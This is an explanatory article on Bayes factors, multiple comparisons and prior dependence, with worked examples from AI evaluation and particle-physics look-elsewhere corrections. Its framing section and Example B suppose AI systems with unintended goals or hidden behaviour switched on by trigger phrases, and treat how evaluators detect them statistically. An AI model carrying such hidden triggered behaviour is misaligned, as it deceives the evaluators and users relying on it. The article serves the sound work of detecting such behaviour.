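# Multiple comparisons and prior dependence in Bayesian model selection for AI evaluation

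## Bayes factors and two ways to score a set of alternatives

Bayesian model selection is a family of methods for comparing rival explanations of the same data. Each explanation is expressed as a statistical model, which assigns a probability to every result an experiment could produce, and the analyst compares the probabilities that the models gave to the observed result. The method has two recurring difficulties. The first, multiple comparisons, is that an analyst who tries many explanations will usually find one that fits well, even when none of them is true. The second, prior dependence, is that the conclusion depends on the weights the analyst gave to the explanations before seeing the data.

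Both difficulties come up in the evaluation of AI systems. An evaluator may suspect that a system has a goal its developer did not intend, follows a particular strategy, or switches to some hidden behaviour when a trigger phrase appears in its input. The suspicion usually covers many possible goals, strengths of preference and trigger phrases, and the evaluator has to compare all of these with the null hypothesis that nothing unusual is going on. Rival hypotheses that share one form and differ only in the value of some parameter make up a grid of alternatives.

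### From likelihood to Bayes factor

A likelihood is the probability of the observed data under one fully specified hypothesis. Suppose a system chooses repeatedly between two options and picks the first with the same rate r every time, whatever it chose before. The likelihood of y such picks in n choices is

P(y | r) = C(n, y) · rʸ · (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ʸ

where C(n, y) counts the orders in which the picks can fall. Dividing by the likelihood under the null gives the likelihood ratio. The counting term is the same in both and drops out.

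A prior probability is the probability that an analyst gives to a hypothesis before the data come in; Bayes's theorem turns it into a posterior probability afterwards. The theorem is simplest in odds. With D for the data, H₁ for the alternative and H₀ for the null,

P(H₁ | D) / P(H₀ | D) = [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₀)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₀)]

or, in the words of Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, posterior odds equal the Bayes factor times the prior odds. Whatever the prior odds were, the data multiply them by the same number, which is why the Bayes factor can serve as a measure of the evidence alone. Odds of 3 correspond to a probability of 3/(1 + 3), or 75%.

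If both hypotheses are fully specified, the Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio. But an alternative that leaves a parameter unspecified doesn't have a likelihood yet. For example, "the system prefers the first option" could mean a rate of 0.55 or 0.95.

An analyst can score such an alternative in two ways. One is to compute the likelihood ratio at every rate on the grid and keep the largest, the best score. The other is to settle beforehand how much weight each rate deserves (these weights are the parameter prior) and to average the likelihoods accordingly. The average is the marginal likelihood:

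P(D | H₁) = Σ P(D | r) · w(r), where the weights w(r) add up to 1

with an integral in place of the sum when the rate can take any value in a range. Farrell and Lewandowsky, in *Bayesian Model Comparison Using Bayes Factors*, describe the contrast as one between the best possible fit of a model and its average fit. Only the average belongs in a Bayes factor. Kass and Raftery are explicit that the analyst integrates over the parameter and does not maximise.

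The reason for averaging is clearer if we think of a model as a forecaster. The marginal likelihood is the probability an analyst could have assigned to the data before seeing any of it. It equals the probability of the first observation, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Kass and Raftery show that the logarithm of the Bayes factor is the difference between two such forecasting records. With equal weight on all rates from 0 to 1, the probability that the next choice is the first option, after y such picks in n choices, is (y + 1)/(n + 2). The forecast therefore starts at one half and is updated after each choice. Navarro (2023), in *A personal essay on Bayes factors*, describes averaging as hedging one's bets when one does not know which parameter value is right. The best score instead evaluates the alternative at a rate that can be identified only from the complete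 data. Because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, the best score is never lower than the Bayes factor for the same grid.

Much of the evidence on searching through alternatives comes from tests that use no priors at all, and these need two more terms. A p-value is the probability, under the null, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one:

p = P(T ≥ t | H₀)

where T measures the departure from the null and t is its observed value. An error rate, by contrast, belongs to a rule for making announcements and not to a single result. Suppose an evaluator announces a hidden preference whenever p is below 0.01. As the Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys (1948), in *Theory of Probability*, pointed out, that evaluator should expect to be wrong, in the long run, in 1 per cent of the cases where the null is true. Neither number is the probability that the null is true.

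A decision rule based on Bayes factors also has an error rate. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, consider a test of whether boys and girls are equally common among 98,451 births. They report a false positive rate of about 0.09% for the rule "prefer the alternative whenever the Bayes factor exceeds 1".

### Jeffreys's scale

People want words for Bayes factors, and Jeffreys supplied the usual ones. He put the null on top of the ratio and took the two hypotheses to be equally probable beforehand. Turned the other way up, with the alternative over the null, his grades are these:

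| Bayes factor | Jeffreys's description of the evidence against the null | Probability of the alternative at even prior odds |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | none: the evidence supports the null | below 50% |
| 1 to 3.2 | not worth more than a bare mention | 50% to 76% |
| 3.2 to 10 | substantial | 76% to 91% |
| 10 to 32 | strong | 91% to 97% |
| 32 to 100 | very strong | 97% to 99% |
| above 100 | decisive | above 99% |

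The cut-offs are a convention, spaced at half-steps on a logarithmic scale (3.2 is about the square root of 10). Kass and Raftery call such categories a rough description of standards of evidence in science, and they prefer their own version, in which "strong" begins at 20 and "very strong" at 150. A Bayes factor of 15 is therefore strong evidence for Jeffreys but only "positive" for Kass and Raftery. Statlect's *Jeffreys scale* also lists a revision by Lee and Wagenmakers, with "anecdotal" at the bottom and "extreme" at the top. Farrell and Lewandowsky add that the evidence does not change in kind when a Bayes factor rises from 3.15 to 3.25. Jeffreys himself thought that an error by a factor of 3 would seldom affect what an investigator does next.

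How much evidence is enough also depends on the context. Kass and Raftery mention an argument from forensic science that evidence should reach odds of 1,000, not 100, before a court treats it as conclusive on its own. The labels also apply only to Bayes factors, which are averages over the alternatives, so a best score of 15 should not be called "strong".

### Example A: one preference, nineteen possible strengths

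An AI system makes 100 independent choices between two options and picks the first option 60 times. The null is a rate of 0.5. The alternatives are the 19 rates 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95. For a rate r the likelihood ratio is

r⁶⁰ (1 − r)⁴⁰ / 0.5¹⁰⁰ = (2r)⁶⁰ × (2 − 2r)⁴⁰

which at r = 0.6 comes to 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or 7.49. The rates that matter are these:

| Rate | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
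|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 0.08 | 1.00 | 4.50 | 7.49 | 4.37 | 0.78 | 0.03 |

The other twelve ratios add up to less than 0.003. The best score is therefore about 7.5. All nineteen add up to 18.26, so with equal weights the Bayes factor is 18.26/19, or 0.96.

A uniform prior over all rates between 0 and 1 gives nearly the same answer. Under that prior, every count from 0 to 100 is equally probable, so a count of 60 has probability 1/101, or 0.0099. Under the null, it has probability 0.0108. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a Bayes factor of 0.91, and Sosa and colleagues' general formulas for binomial data give the same number.

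At even prior odds, an evaluator who treated the best score as a Bayes factor would report a probability of 7.49/8.49, or 88%, that the system has a preference. The equal-weight grid gives 49% and the uniform prior 48%. Jeffreys's term for the evidence under the best score is "substantial", while under either average the evidence very slightly supports the null. The two-sided p-value is 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

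The gap comes from the weight that the alternative spends on rates the data rule out. Fourteen of the nineteen rates have likelihood ratios below 0.1. Together they hold 74% of the weight and contribute 0.12 to the sum of 18.26. This is not a blanket penalty on flexible hypotheses. Had the system picked the first option 70 times, the same uniform prior would have produced a Bayes factor of about 427, because the null would then have forecast the result very badly. (That the grid contains 0.5 itself, a copy of the null, hardly matters: without it the average is still 0.96.)

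One can fairly object that nobody who suspects a mild preference would put as much weight on 0.95 as on 0.6, and other parameter priors do change the figure. But only a prior with all its weight on 0.6 gives 7.49, and an evaluator who chose that rate after seeing 60 picks did not have that prior.

A real coin gives almost the same result. In 2002 *The Guardian* reported that a Belgian one-euro coin, spun on its edge 250 times, had come up heads 140 times, and quoted a statistician who put the chance of so extreme a result from an unbiased coin (the p-value) at less than 7%. In *Hypothesis Testing*, a chapter of Think Bayes, Allen Downey calculates the Bayes factor for bias under several meanings of "biased". If it means a heads rate of 140/250, the rate in the data, the Bayes factor is 6.1. Downey calls this bogus, since by that definition any result except an exact even split would count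 as evidence of bias. Averaged over the whole range of rates, the Bayes factor is 0.47. If "biased" means a rate of either 0.4 or 0.6, it is 1.3, and with weights that peak at one half and fall away on both sides, it is 0.84. The last three Bayes factors differ in which hypothesis they favor, but all are weak evidence, and the case for bias looks substantial only when the rate is taken from the data.

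### Example B: fifty possible triggers

In Example A all the alternatives compete over the same 100 choices, so neighbouring rates get similar scores. A search for a hidden trigger has a different structure. An evaluator has a list of fifty phrases, any one of which might switch on a hidden behaviour, and tests each phrase on separate data. For each phrase the evaluator computes a standardised result z, the number of standard errors by which the behaviour is more frequent with the phrase than without it. (A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in such a measurement.)

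If no phrase works, each z follows the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Alternative k holds that only trigger k works and that it shifts the mean of its own result to 3. The other forty-nine results then have the same probability under alternative k as under the null, and they cancel. What remains is the ratio of two normal densities at trigger k:

exp(−(z − 3)²/2) / exp(−z²/2) = exp(3z − 4.5)

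A result of z = 0 gives a likelihood ratio of 0.011, and z = 1.5 gives exactly 1. At z = 3 the ratio is 90, which would be very strong evidence on Jeffreys's scale if the evaluator had tested only that phrase. With fifty phrases, the best score is the ratio for the phrase with the largest z, and any of the fifty could have produced a large z by chance. With equal weights, the Bayes factor for "one of these triggers works" is the mean of the fifty ratios.

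### Which alternatives, what weights, what odds

Jeffreys remarked in his preface that people sometimes find it paradoxical that "the answer depends not only on the observations but on the question", though he thought it should be a platitude. In both examples, posing the question involves three choices that are easy to confuse: which alternatives to include, how to weight them against one another, and how much prior probability to give the whole set relative to the null.

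The choice of which alternatives to include changes the average but may not change the best score. If the evaluator in Example A lists only the nine rates above 0.5, because a preference for the other option was never in question, the equal-weight Bayes factor doubles to 1.9 while the best score stays at 7.49. The choice also limits what a comparison can find. If the phrase that works is not among the fifty triggers listed, no weighting of those fifty will reveal it. Navarro doubts that the true model is on the list in almost any statistical problem worth caring about, but still finds Bayes factors useful where she trusts the prior, the models and the numerical approximations.

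The weights are the parameter prior. Downey's uniform and peaked priors for the euro coin cover the same range of rates but give Bayes factors of 0.47 and 0.84, so the difference comes only from the weights. In Example B, equal weights mean 1/50 for each phrase, but an evaluator with a reason to suspect one phrase could give it more weight, provided the reason does not come from the test results.

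The Bayes factor leaves out the prior odds, which concern the alternative as a whole. Sosa and colleagues use separate notation for a model's prior over its parameters and the prior probability of the model itself. Jeffreys gave the null value half the prior probability, or even odds, whenever earlier considerations had singled that value out. Other odds can reverse the conclusion. An evaluator who had named the rate 0.6 before the test could properly use the 7.49 from Example A as a Bayes factor. The posterior probability of that alternative would then be 88% at even prior odds, but 7% at prior odds of 1 to 99.

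All three choices affect the posterior odds of any single alternative. If the alternative is on the list, its posterior odds against the null are the prior odds of the whole set, times its weight within the set, times its likelihood ratio. On the full grid of Example A, at even prior odds, the rate 0.6 has odds of 1 × 1/19 × 7.49, or 0.39, against the null. Its posterior probability is 20%, less than half of the 49% for the grid as a whole. In Example B, even prior odds and equal weights give each trigger a prior probability of 1%. Averaging over the fifty triggers already corrects for the search, so an evaluator who also divides the prior odds by fifty corrects for it twice. Multiplying even prior odds by the best score makes no correction for the search.

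## Mathematical results on reporting the best score

Write L₁, L₂, …, L_K for the likelihood ratios of K alternatives on one set of data, M for the largest of them (the best score) and B for the Bayes factor. With equal weights,

B = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_K) / K

None of the ratios is negative and M is among them, so the sum is at least M. None is larger than M, so the sum is at most K × M. Dividing by K gives

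M/K ≤ B ≤ M

If the K alternatives have equal weights, an evaluator who reports the best score as the Bayes factor therefore overstates the evidence by a factor between 1 and K. The factor is 1 when all the alternatives fit the data equally well, and K when one alternative fits and the others have ratios of 0. If the weights are unequal, the Bayes factor is at least the best score times the weight of the alternative that achieved it.

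A reader can use this bound to check a published claim without seeing the full results. A best score of 40 from a search over 200 equally weighted alternatives is compatible with any Bayes factor from 0.2 to 40, so the reader can't tell which hypothesis the data favour. With a best score of 4,000 from the same search, the Bayes factor must be at least 20.

In Example A, the bound puts the Bayes factor between 0.39 and 7.49, and the actual value is 0.96. The best score overstates it by a factor of 7.8, less than the maximum of 19, because several neighbouring rates fit almost as well as 0.6. Example B is much closer to the worst case. If the largest z among the fifty phrases is 3, the best score is 90 and the Bayes factor is at least 1.8. The other forty-nine phrases add about 0.5 on average when the null is true, bringing the Bayes factor to about 2.3. At even prior odds, this gives a 70%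 probability that one of the triggers works, whereas using the best score would give 99%.

### How often the null produces a large ratio

Averaging also limits how often a true null can produce strong evidence against itself. Suppose the null is simple, meaning that it has no free parameters and gives each possible data set x a definite probability P₀(x). The alternative, averaged over its parameter prior, gives x the probability P₁(x). The mean of the Bayes factor when the null is true is then

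E₀[B] = Σ P₀(x) × P₁(x)/P₀(x) = Σ P₁(x) ≤ 1

where the sum runs over the data sets that are possible under the null. Now pick any positive threshold c. In samples where B reaches c it contributes at least c to this mean, and in all other samples it contributes at least 0. The mean is therefore at least c × P₀(B ≥ c), and since the mean is at most 1,

P₀(B ≥ c) ≤ 1/c

The second step is Markov's inequality. It implies that a Bayes factor of 10 or more turns up in at most 10% of null samples, however many alternatives the evaluator included and however they were weighted, provided that the evaluator fixed the weights before seeing the data. (Statisticians call any non-negative quantity with this bounded mean an e-value, and a later section covers its use in sequential tests.)

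No such general guarantee exists for the best score. Its mean under the null is a sum in which every data set counts with the probability given to it by whichever alternative favours it most, and that sum can be as large as K. For the nineteen rates of Example A it is about 9. All that Markov's inequality gives in general is

P₀(M ≥ c) ≤ K/c

With fifty alternatives, the best score must reach 500 for this guarantee to match the one for a Bayes factor of 10. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) make the same point about a continuous range of alternatives in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, a review for particle physicists. The maximum over the range loses the property, but a weighted average keeps it if the analyst chose the weights in advance.

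The null is not simple if the evaluator does not know how often a behaviour occurs without any trigger, because that rate is then a free parameter. The guarantee still holds on average over the null's prior on the rate, but it can fail at particular rates. Grosso and colleagues warn that a ratio computed against one null in a family can have a mean above 1 under another.

Berkes and Fiser (2011), in *A frequentist two-sample test based on Bayesian model selection*, give an example in which several of these conditions fail together. Their test asks whether two groups of measurements have different means. It computes one Bayes factor for an alternative with equal variances and another for an alternative with unequal variances, then keeps the larger. The null has an unknown mean and variance, and the priors on the means are centred on the observed averages, so they depend on the data. Berkes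 and Fiser drew 100,000 null data sets for each sample size. With three measurements per group, the larger Bayes factor exceeded 3 in 22% of the data sets and 10 in 9%. With 100 per group, the rates were 15% and 4%.

These rates are all within the 2/c that Markov's inequality would allow for the larger of two proper Bayes factors. But they show that the same Bayes factor can correspond to different error rates. To hold false positives at 5%, Berkes and Fiser needed a threshold of 19.8 with three measurements per group but only 7.7 with 100.

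### Nineteen rates and fifty phrases

How much damage the best score does depends on how alike the alternatives are. The two examples are near opposite ends of the range.

In Example A, write the rate as 0.5 + d. For small d, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio after y picks of the first option in 100 choices is approximately

ln L ≈ 4d(y − 50) − 200d²

This is largest at d = (y − 50)/100, where it equals (y − 50)²/50. Under the null the count has a standard deviation of 5, so with z = (y − 50)/5 the result becomes

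2 ln M ≈ z²

Under the null, z is roughly standard normal, so twice the log of the best score roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. Wilks's theorem is the general form of this result. For 60 picks, z is 2 and the approximation gives M = e², or 7.39, close to the exact 7.49.

The best score passes 10 when z² exceeds 2 ln 10, or 4.61. This happens when z is above 2.15 or below −2.15, which has a probability of 3.2%. The exact binomial probability is slightly higher, at 3.5%, because counts are whole numbers. Sixty picks give a best score of 7.49 and 61 give 11.2, so the best score passes 10 when the count is at least 61 or at most 39. Using 1,999 rates instead of nineteen would not change this probability, because 60 picks would still score 7.49 and 61 would still pass 10.

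So in Example A the best score produces false alarms even less often than the 10% that Markov's inequality allows for a Bayes factor. But the probability that the evaluator reports is too high. After 61 picks, the best score of 11.2 corresponds to 92% at even prior odds, while the equal-weight Bayes factor of 1.5 corresponds to 59%. Suppose that half of a large collection of systems have no preference and the other half have rates spread evenly over the nineteen values. Of the systems that pick the first option exactly 61 times, 59% come from the second half. An evaluator who reports 92% for each of them expects to be wrong about 8% of the time but is wrong about 41% of the time.

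In Example B the alternatives have nothing in common. The ratio for one phrase is exp(3z − 4.5), which passes 10 when z exceeds (4.5 + ln 10)/3, or 2.27. For a phrase without effect the probability of that is 1.17%. The fifty results are independent, so the probability that at least one of them passes is

1 − (1 − 0.0117)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.44

When no phrase works, an evaluator who reports the best score will therefore still find a "strong" trigger in 44% of searches. The median best score in these searches is 8.3. With 500 phrases, the best score would exceed 10 in 99.7% of such searches.

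The average of the fifty ratios reaches 10 when their sum reaches 500. A single phrase's ratio exceeds 500 if its z exceeds (4.5 + ln 500)/3, or 3.57, which has a probability of 0.018%. With fifty phrases, the probability that at least one ratio exceeds 500 is 0.9%. Including cases where the sum reaches 500 but no single ratio does brings the total to about 1%.

| Probability of passing 10 when the null is true | One alternative, named in advance | Best score | Equal-weight Bayes factor |
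|---|---|---|---|
| Example A (19 rates, one set of choices) | 1.8% | 3.5% | 0.35% |
| Example B (50 phrases, separate data) | 1.2% | 44% | about 1% |

In Example A, a count that is high by chance raises the scores of all the rates just above one half together, so adding an eighteenth or nineteenth alternative barely increases the chance of a false alarm. Searching the whole grid only doubles the error rate of testing 0.6 alone, because the search also picks up departures below one half. In Example B, where each phrase has separate data, the search multiplies the error rate by 38.

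Averaging lowers the error rate, but at the same threshold it also misses more real triggers. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2016) proposes judging a testing rule by its power (the probability of rejecting the null when the alternative is true) divided by its type I error (the probability of rejecting a true null). For one phrase named in advance, the rule "reject if the ratio passes 10" has a power of 77% and a type I error of 1.2%, which gives a quotient of about 66. When the rule is applied to the best of fifty phrases, one of which works, power is 87% but the quotient falls to 2. Using the average instead raises the quotient to about 30 but lowers power to about 30%. Averaging therefore makes an announced trigger credible again, and collecting more data per phrase is the way to keep that credibility while missing fewer real triggers.

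### The look-elsewhere effect

Particle physicists have worked on this problem for decades, because they often search for a new particle without knowing its mass. The particle would appear as a bump, an excess of events near one mass, on top of a smooth background. The analyst tests every mass in a range and reports the largest excess. The local p-value treats that mass as if the analyst had named it in advance. The global p-value is the probability, under the null, of an excess at least as large anywhere in the range. Physicists call the gap between the two the look-elsewhere effect and measure it by the trials factor:

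trials factor = global p-value / local p-value

When the best of fifty phrases has z = 3, the local p-value is 0.00135 and the global p-value is 0.065, so the trials factor (the global p-value divided by the local one) is 48. For 60 picks in Example A, with 0.6 as the rate named in advance, the trials factor is 2.

Two standard corrections apply to a list of separate tests. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest p-value, p, by the number of tests, K. It bounds the family-wise error rate however the tests depend on each other, but is too conservative when they overlap. The Šidák correction replaces p with 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, which is exact for independent tests and gives the 44% above.

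A continuous range of masses is harder, because there is no obvious number of tests. The statistician R. B. Davies analysed this case in 1977 and 1987 as a test with a parameter that exists only under the alternative. If there is no new particle, there is no mass to estimate, and the null hypothesis predicts the same data whatever mass is assumed. Wilks's theorem does not apply, because it assumes that the data would pin down every parameter. Grosso and colleagues cite an example from Davies's second paper, a two-phase regression, in which ignoring this problem makes a nominal 5% test give false positives 20.8% of the time.

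This explains why Examples A and B behave so differently. Wilks's theorem applies to Example A because the rate is still defined under the null, where it equals 0.5. In Example B there is no trigger under the null, so the trigger's identity is undefined and the theorem does not apply.

Davies's solution starts from a curve. For each location θ let q(θ) be twice the log of the likelihood ratio, maximised over the strength of the signal. If the highest point of the curve is above some level c, then either the curve was already above c at the left end of the range or it crossed c from below somewhere further on. The probability of at least one such upcrossing is no larger than the expected number of them, so

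P(max q > c) ≤ P(χ²₁ > c) + E[N(c)]

where N(c) is the number of upcrossings and χ²₁ is a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. The first term is the local p-value. At high levels the bound is nearly exact, because two upcrossings in one data set are then very rare.

The expected number of upcrossings at a high level is hard to simulate, since almost no simulated data set has any. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, avoid this by counting at a low level and extrapolating. Their recipe is as follows:

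1. Simulate a small number of data sets, about a hundred, in which there is no signal.
2. Compute the curve q(θ) for each, and count how often it crosses a low level c₀, such as 0.5.
3. Scale the average count up to the observed level with Davies's formula, E[N(c)] = E[N(c₀)] × exp(−(c − c₀)/2).
4. Add the local p-value.

In Gross and Vitells's example, a bump of unknown position on a background of known shape, 100 simulations gave an average of 4.34 crossings. For an excess of 3 standard deviations (c = 9), the third step gives 4.34 × e^(−4.25), or 0.062. Adding the local p-value of 0.0027 gives a global p-value of 0.065 and a trials factor of 24. For 5 standard deviations, the trials factor is 37. They checked the formula against about a million simulated data sets and found an excellent match at high levels. Simulating a 5-standard-deviation result directly would take on the order of ten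 million data sets.

The trials factor in this example grows with the size of the excess, even though the range stays the same. Gross and Vitells attribute this to two effects. The range contains several effectively independent regions (5.58 on average in their example), and within each region the analyst also moves the location to the top of the fluctuation, which acts like fitting one more parameter. A fixed correction for the whole range will therefore be too weak for the most striking results.

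The recipe needs a curve, so the alternatives must have a natural order. It would suit a search over a continuous setting. But a list of trigger phrases has no order, so the Bonferroni and Šidák corrections are the natural choice there.

### Volumes in place of simulations

Bayer and Seljak (2020), in *The look-elsewhere effect from a unified Bayesian and frequentist perspective*, connect the trials factor with the Bayes factor. If the likelihood has one dominant peak that is roughly bell-shaped, with standard deviation σ, the area under the peak is its height times √(2π)σ. Averaging over a flat prior means dividing that area by the width of the prior range. Therefore

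Bayes factor ≈ best score × posterior volume / prior volume

where the posterior volume is √(2π)σ for one parameter. The last fraction is the share of the prior range that the data still allow.

For Example A, the standard error of the rate is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 0.049, and the posterior volume is 2.507 × 0.049, or 0.123. The uniform prior from 0 to 1 has volume 1, so the approximation gives 7.49 × 0.123 = 0.92, against an exact value of 0.91. The grid of nineteen rates at steps of 0.05 has volume 0.95, and the approximation gives 0.97, against an exact value of 0.96. About eight distinguishable rates fit into the range from 0 to 1, so the best score is about eight times too large.

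That factor of eight is not a trials factor, however, because the rate in Example A measures the strength of a signal, not its location. Bayer and Seljak identify the trials factor with the ratio of prior to posterior volume for the location parameters only. Spreading prior weight over many strengths lowers the Bayes factor by a factor of eight, but searching over them raises the error rate only by a factor of two. Grosso and colleagues note that the penalty for strength has no counterpart in the error rate, depends on an arbitrary choice of prior and, if the prior is broad enough, favours the null whatever the data (the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, which the next section covers). For location, the Bayesian and error-rate penalties are roughly equal, so that part of the correction is much less open to dispute.

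To keep strength from adding a penalty, Bayer and Seljak set the width of its prior to roughly the strength they observed. They concede that a strict Bayesian may reject a prior that depends on the data, and the method is best judged by its error rates. With N for the volume ratio, the global p-value is

global p ≈ 1 − exp(−N × local p)

Bayer and Seljak tested this formula on 100,000 simulated data sets without a signal. The error rate it predicted stayed close to the observed rate as they varied the search range a hundredfold and the number of searched dimensions from one to three.

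Two of their examples show how large the correction can be. In a simulated search over positions from 0 to 1,000, the real signal at 500 had q ≈ 10, a likelihood ratio of about 150, while a noise peak elsewhere had q ≈ 14, a ratio of about 1,100. The best score exaggerated the evidence and belonged to the wrong alternative. The other example uses 2013 data from the Planck satellite, which measured radiation left over from the early universe. Bayer and Seljak looked for an oscillating pattern of unknown frequency and phase. The best fit had q = 15.4, a likelihood ratio of about 2,200, which would be a result of 4 standard deviations without the correction. With it, the result was 1.3 standard deviations, with a global p-value of 0.20. In the 2015 data the p-value was about 1.

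### What counts as elsewhere

Grosso and colleagues work through a simulated search of data that contain no signal. The data set has 100,000 events on a smoothly falling background between 0 and 10, and the analyst looks for a bump of width 0.2 at 350 positions. The highest value of q is about 4.5, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 9.5. Taken alone, this is a local excess of 2.1 standard deviations, with a p-value of about 0.017. The global p-value is about 0.65, so roughly two out of three such searches would produce a best score at least as high when no signal exists. For a larger excess, at q = 10, four methods (upcrossings counted directly, the Gross–Vitells recipe, brute-force simulation, and Bayer and Seljak's volumes) give a trials factor between 50 and 53 on this grid. A Bonferroni correction would have used 350 because it ignores the overlap between neighbouring positions.

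Such calculations presuppose that everyone agrees on the range of the search. Grosso and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "elsewhere":

- within a single distribution, such as all the masses on one plot;
- across several analyses, such as all searches for the same particle through different decay products, or all searches of one type at an experiment;
- across all analyses at a laboratory.

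Each meaning of "elsewhere" is wider than the one before and gives a larger trials factor for the same excess. By convention, physicists compute the global p-value for the range of the published analysis and use a strict threshold of 5 standard deviations to account for the wider meanings. The convention goes back to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld, who estimated that his field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. At that rate, chance alone would produce several excesses of 4 standard deviations every year, but one of 5 standard deviations only about every 35 years. Grosso and colleagues consider a global p-value incomplete unless the analyst states which meaning of "elsewhere" it covers.

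The same ambiguity applies to Example B. The evaluator tried fifty phrases within one test. If they tried the same phrases against ten different hidden behaviours, they made 500 comparisons, and colleagues may have tested other systems in the same week. Using a Bayes factor does not remove the ambiguity. An evaluator who spreads prior weight over the fifty phrases has also defined "elsewhere" as those fifty, only earlier and more visibly than someone who corrects a p-value afterwards.

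No formula can correct for a search whose extent nobody recorded. This problem arose in a dispute over a possible new particle with a mass of 151 GeV. The physicists who claimed to see it multiplied their local p-value by an assumed trials factor of 5. *Comment on "Accumulating Evidence for the Associate Production of a Neutral Scalar"* (2021) calculated the factor with simulations and the Gross–Vitells method and found about 12, which left a global significance of about 3.5 standard deviations. The critics added that this correction was still incomplete because they did not know the original analysis plan, so they could not tell which tests and data sets the claimants would have chosen had the data been different.

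### Upper bounds on the Bayes factor

An evaluator who can't settle on a parameter prior can still find an upper bound on the Bayes factor across all reasonable priors. The best score is one such bound. For a single normally distributed result with standard error 1, and an alternative that can take any mean, it equals exp(z²/2). Restricting the class of priors gives a much smaller upper bound.

Edwards, Lindman and Savage (1963), in *Bayesian statistical inference for psychological research*, considered normal priors with their centre at the null value, so that small effects are more probable than large ones and both directions are equally probable. If the prior has variance τ² and v stands for 1 + τ², the result z has variance v under the alternative, and the Bayes factor is

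B = v^(−1/2) × exp[(z²/2)(1 − 1/v)]

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives v = z², and substituting it back gives the bound

B ≤ exp(z²/2) / (|z|√e), for |z| ≥ 1

Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, derived a bound that needs only the p-value:

B ≤ 1 / (e × p × ln(1/p)), for p < 1/e

The bound's class of alternatives is defined by how p-values behave when the alternative is true. Under the null, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Under the alternative, small p-values should be more common, as they are in the simple family of densities ζp^(ζ−1), with ζ between 0 and 1. Maximising the density at the observed p-value over ζ gives the bound. *On the Interpretation of P-Values* (Sellke, 2017) shows that the bound also holds for a wider class, in which ln(1/p) has a decreasing hazard rate under the alternative.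 (The hazard rate at a value is the density there divided by the probability of exceeding it.) Normal priors centred at the null satisfy this condition, so the bound of Edwards and colleagues is always the lower of the two in a two-sided normal test.

| Two-sided p-value | z | Any prior: exp(z²/2) | Normal priors centred on the null | Sellke–Bayarri–Berger class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.96 | 6.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
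| 0.01 | 2.58 | 27.6 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.005 | 2.81 | 51.4 | 11.1 | 13.9 |
| 0.001 | 3.29 | 224 | 41.4 | 53.3 |

Under priors of these kinds, a p-value of 0.05 therefore corresponds to a Bayes factor of at most about 2.5, a value Jeffreys would call "not worth more than a bare mention". The prior need not be normal for a similar bound to hold. *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis* (Berger and Sellke, 1987) requires only that the prior be symmetric with a single peak at the null value, and obtains upper bounds of 2.45 at p = 0.05 and 8.2 at p = 0.01. *Testing Precise Hypotheses* (Berger and Delampady, 1987) extends the comparison to binomial data like those of Example A and again finds a conflict between the p-value and the Bayesian measures.

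For 60 picks in 100 choices, the bound of Edwards and colleagues is 2.2 and the p-value bound is 2.3, each with a small error because counts are discrete. At even prior odds, an evaluator whose prior favours mild preferences over strong ones can report a probability of at most about 70%. The uniform prior gave 48%, and the best score gave 88%. Evaluators can still disagree about the prior, but no prior in this class makes 60 picks substantial evidence.

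The rate 0.6, named before the test, lies outside both classes, and its Bayes factor of 7.49 exceeds both bounds. Sellke also finds that the p-value bound can fail badly for t-tests on very small samples. With three degrees of freedom and p = 0.001, some normal priors on the standardised effect give Bayes factors more than 2.5 times the bound. The bound may also fail when researchers run a formal test only after preliminary data have suggested an effect, because the effects that survive this screening tend to cluster away from zero.

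Most importantly, the formula assumes a p-value that is uniform under the null, and the smallest of fifty p-values is not uniform. For z = 3 in Example B, the local p-value of 0.00135 would give a bound of 41, while the global p-value of 0.065 gives 2.1. The Bayes factor for an evaluator who is told only the largest z is 2.3, slightly above the second bound, because a shift of exactly 3, like the rate 0.6, is more specific than the class of alternatives that the bound covers.

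## Mathematical results on the choice of prior

An upper bound covers a whole class of priors, but an evaluator who wants an actual Bayes factor has to choose one. Suppose the evaluator in Example A suspected a mild preference for the first option, at a rate somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7. A uniform prior on that range has density 1/0.2, or 5, so the Bayes factor is

5 × ∫ (2r)⁶⁰ (2 − 2r)⁴⁰ dr, for r from 0.5 to 0.7, which comes to about 4.4

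The uniform prior on all rates gave 0.91. About 96% of the area under the likelihood curve lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and the narrower prior has five times the density there (0.91 × 0.96 × 5 is 4.4). Other ranges give other answers for the same 60 picks:

| Rates with equal prior density | Bayes factor | Probability of the alternative at even prior odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.91 | 48% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.8 | 64% |
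| 0.5 to 0.7 | 4.4 | 81% |
| 0.55 to 0.65 | 6.4 | 86% |
| 0.7 to 1 | 0.05 | 4% |

An evaluator who suspected only a strong preference (a rate above 0.7) would count the 60 picks as evidence against that preference, at odds of about 22 to 1.

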